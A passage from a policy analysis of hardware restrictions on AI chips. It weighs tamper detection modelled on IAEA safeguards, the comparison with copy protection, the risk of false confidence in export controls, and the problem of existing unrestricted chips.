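The main objection is that nobody knows how to build such a device for an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne, who favour the approach, think states can probably defeat the best enclosures sold today. IFP's programme would end with a prototype, which the industry would still have to turn into a product. But $30 million is only about 0.1% of the price of a million chips, so the research seems worth funding even if success is unlikely, though signing a treaty that assumed success would be much riskier.

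#### Leaving evidence, as nuclear inspections do

Ansari would settle for detecting tampering by states rather than preventing it, and compares this to how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works. The agency can't physically prevent a country from diverting nuclear material, but it keeps accounts of the declared material and checks them with inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. A chip registry would correspond to the accounts, and power monitoring to the environmental samples.

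The IAEA's targets suggest what such a system would need. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the material is ready for use. The comparable figures for AI chips would be the 10,000 chips and 29 days used earlier. But an attacker with 100,000 chips would need only three days, and no inspection system works that fast.

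Ansari acknowledges several weaknesses in the comparison. Plutonium is radioactive, so border guards can detect it, whereas a smuggled chip looks like other electronics. The nuclear system took decades to build and depends on the consent of its members. Trained models are also easy to copy, so seizing the chips after a violation may not undo it.

Detection is also of little use unless someone acts on it. In 1992 the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium, but the country still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

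Avellar makes a more modest case for export controls, arguing that a check is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. This claim is easier to defend because even an unreliable check can produce leads for investigators, but it doesn't show that a determined state would fail to evade the controls.

#### The comparison with copy protection

Rohlf (2024) argues that these restrictions are very similar in concept to the digital locks on films and games. In both cases the attacker owns the device and can study it for as long as they like. Rohlf concludes that a restriction has to be "near perfect" to be valuable in the long term. The iPhone's security processor has resisted attacks well, but Rohlf expects a state to spend far more on unlocking AI chips than anyone spends on unlocking phones.

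The comparison is convincing for class breaks, since an exploit for a flaw in shared firmware could spread as easily as a tool for copying films. It is weaker for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, because unlocking a chip provides only that chip's computing power, while an unlocked film can be copied for the whole world. Rohlf accepts this distinction and says that the cost of an attack should at least grow in proportion to the number of devices.

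However, a model trained on unlocked chips can easily be copied. A restriction on training therefore has to prevent the first successful run, while a restriction on running models at scale can still be useful if it sometimes fails.

#### False confidence

Some sceptics worry that a weak restriction could do more harm than none. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time location tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context. Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, which weakens the first claim, though those chips belong to customers who agreed to use it. The second claim is stronger because people can easily rent chips remotely.

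Ansari, who supports hardware controls, also warns that ignoring attackers could create "a false sense of security" and delay better alternatives. The danger is greatest if governments relax other controls in return. Suppose a government allows exports of 100,000 chips to a region where smugglers divert 10%, or 10,000. It then requires a restriction that makes 70% of diverted chips useless and, reassured, raises the limit to 500,000. If smugglers still divert 10%, they get 50,000 chips and can use 15,000 of them, which gives them more computing power than before even though the restriction works fairly well.

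In this example, the government could raise exports to about 333,000 chips before the smugglers were better off. The calculation requires a realistic estimate of how often the restriction fails, which is a good reason to test it before relaxing export limits. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund research into immature mechanisms rather than pass laws that assume they already work.

#### Chips without the restriction

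Rohlf's most serious objection is that attackers can use chips that never had the restriction. Rohlf argues that the restriction offers "no protection at all" unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it needs.

This objection has a lot of weight because the existing stock of chips is large and no restriction on future chips would affect it. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips in China had the computing power of 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If someone could run them all together at 40% of full speed, the chips would reach the EU's threshold in under 11 hours.

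Aarne and Petrie would start with a census of unrestricted chips, based on manufacturers' records. Inspectors would then check that owners weren't combining these chips into large undeclared clusters, and some of the chips could be recalled and fitted with guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie concede that it would be hard to prove that no government had a secret data centre.

They also argue that a restriction needs to cover only the moving frontier. Better algorithms let people do more with old chips, but they also help those with the newest and largest clusters, who can use their lead to develop defences. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit a rival's relative power. It is less convincing for a fixed danger, such as a model that can help design a bioweapon, because old chips will eventually be enough to train one, and the defences may not be ready by then.

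An imperfect restriction could still serve narrower goals, such as verifying what a particular company did with particular chips or making new chips less useful to smugglers. Aarne and Petrie accept that it would not be enough to enforce global rules, because a country with its own chip factories could make chips without the restriction. Governments would need an agreement to prevent that.

The chance to introduce restrictions through a few manufacturers may also be running out. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, this leverage erodes by about 2032, and in the optimistic one, by about 2036. If serious development began in December 2026 and took the 5.5 to 8 years Ansari estimates, restricted chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034.
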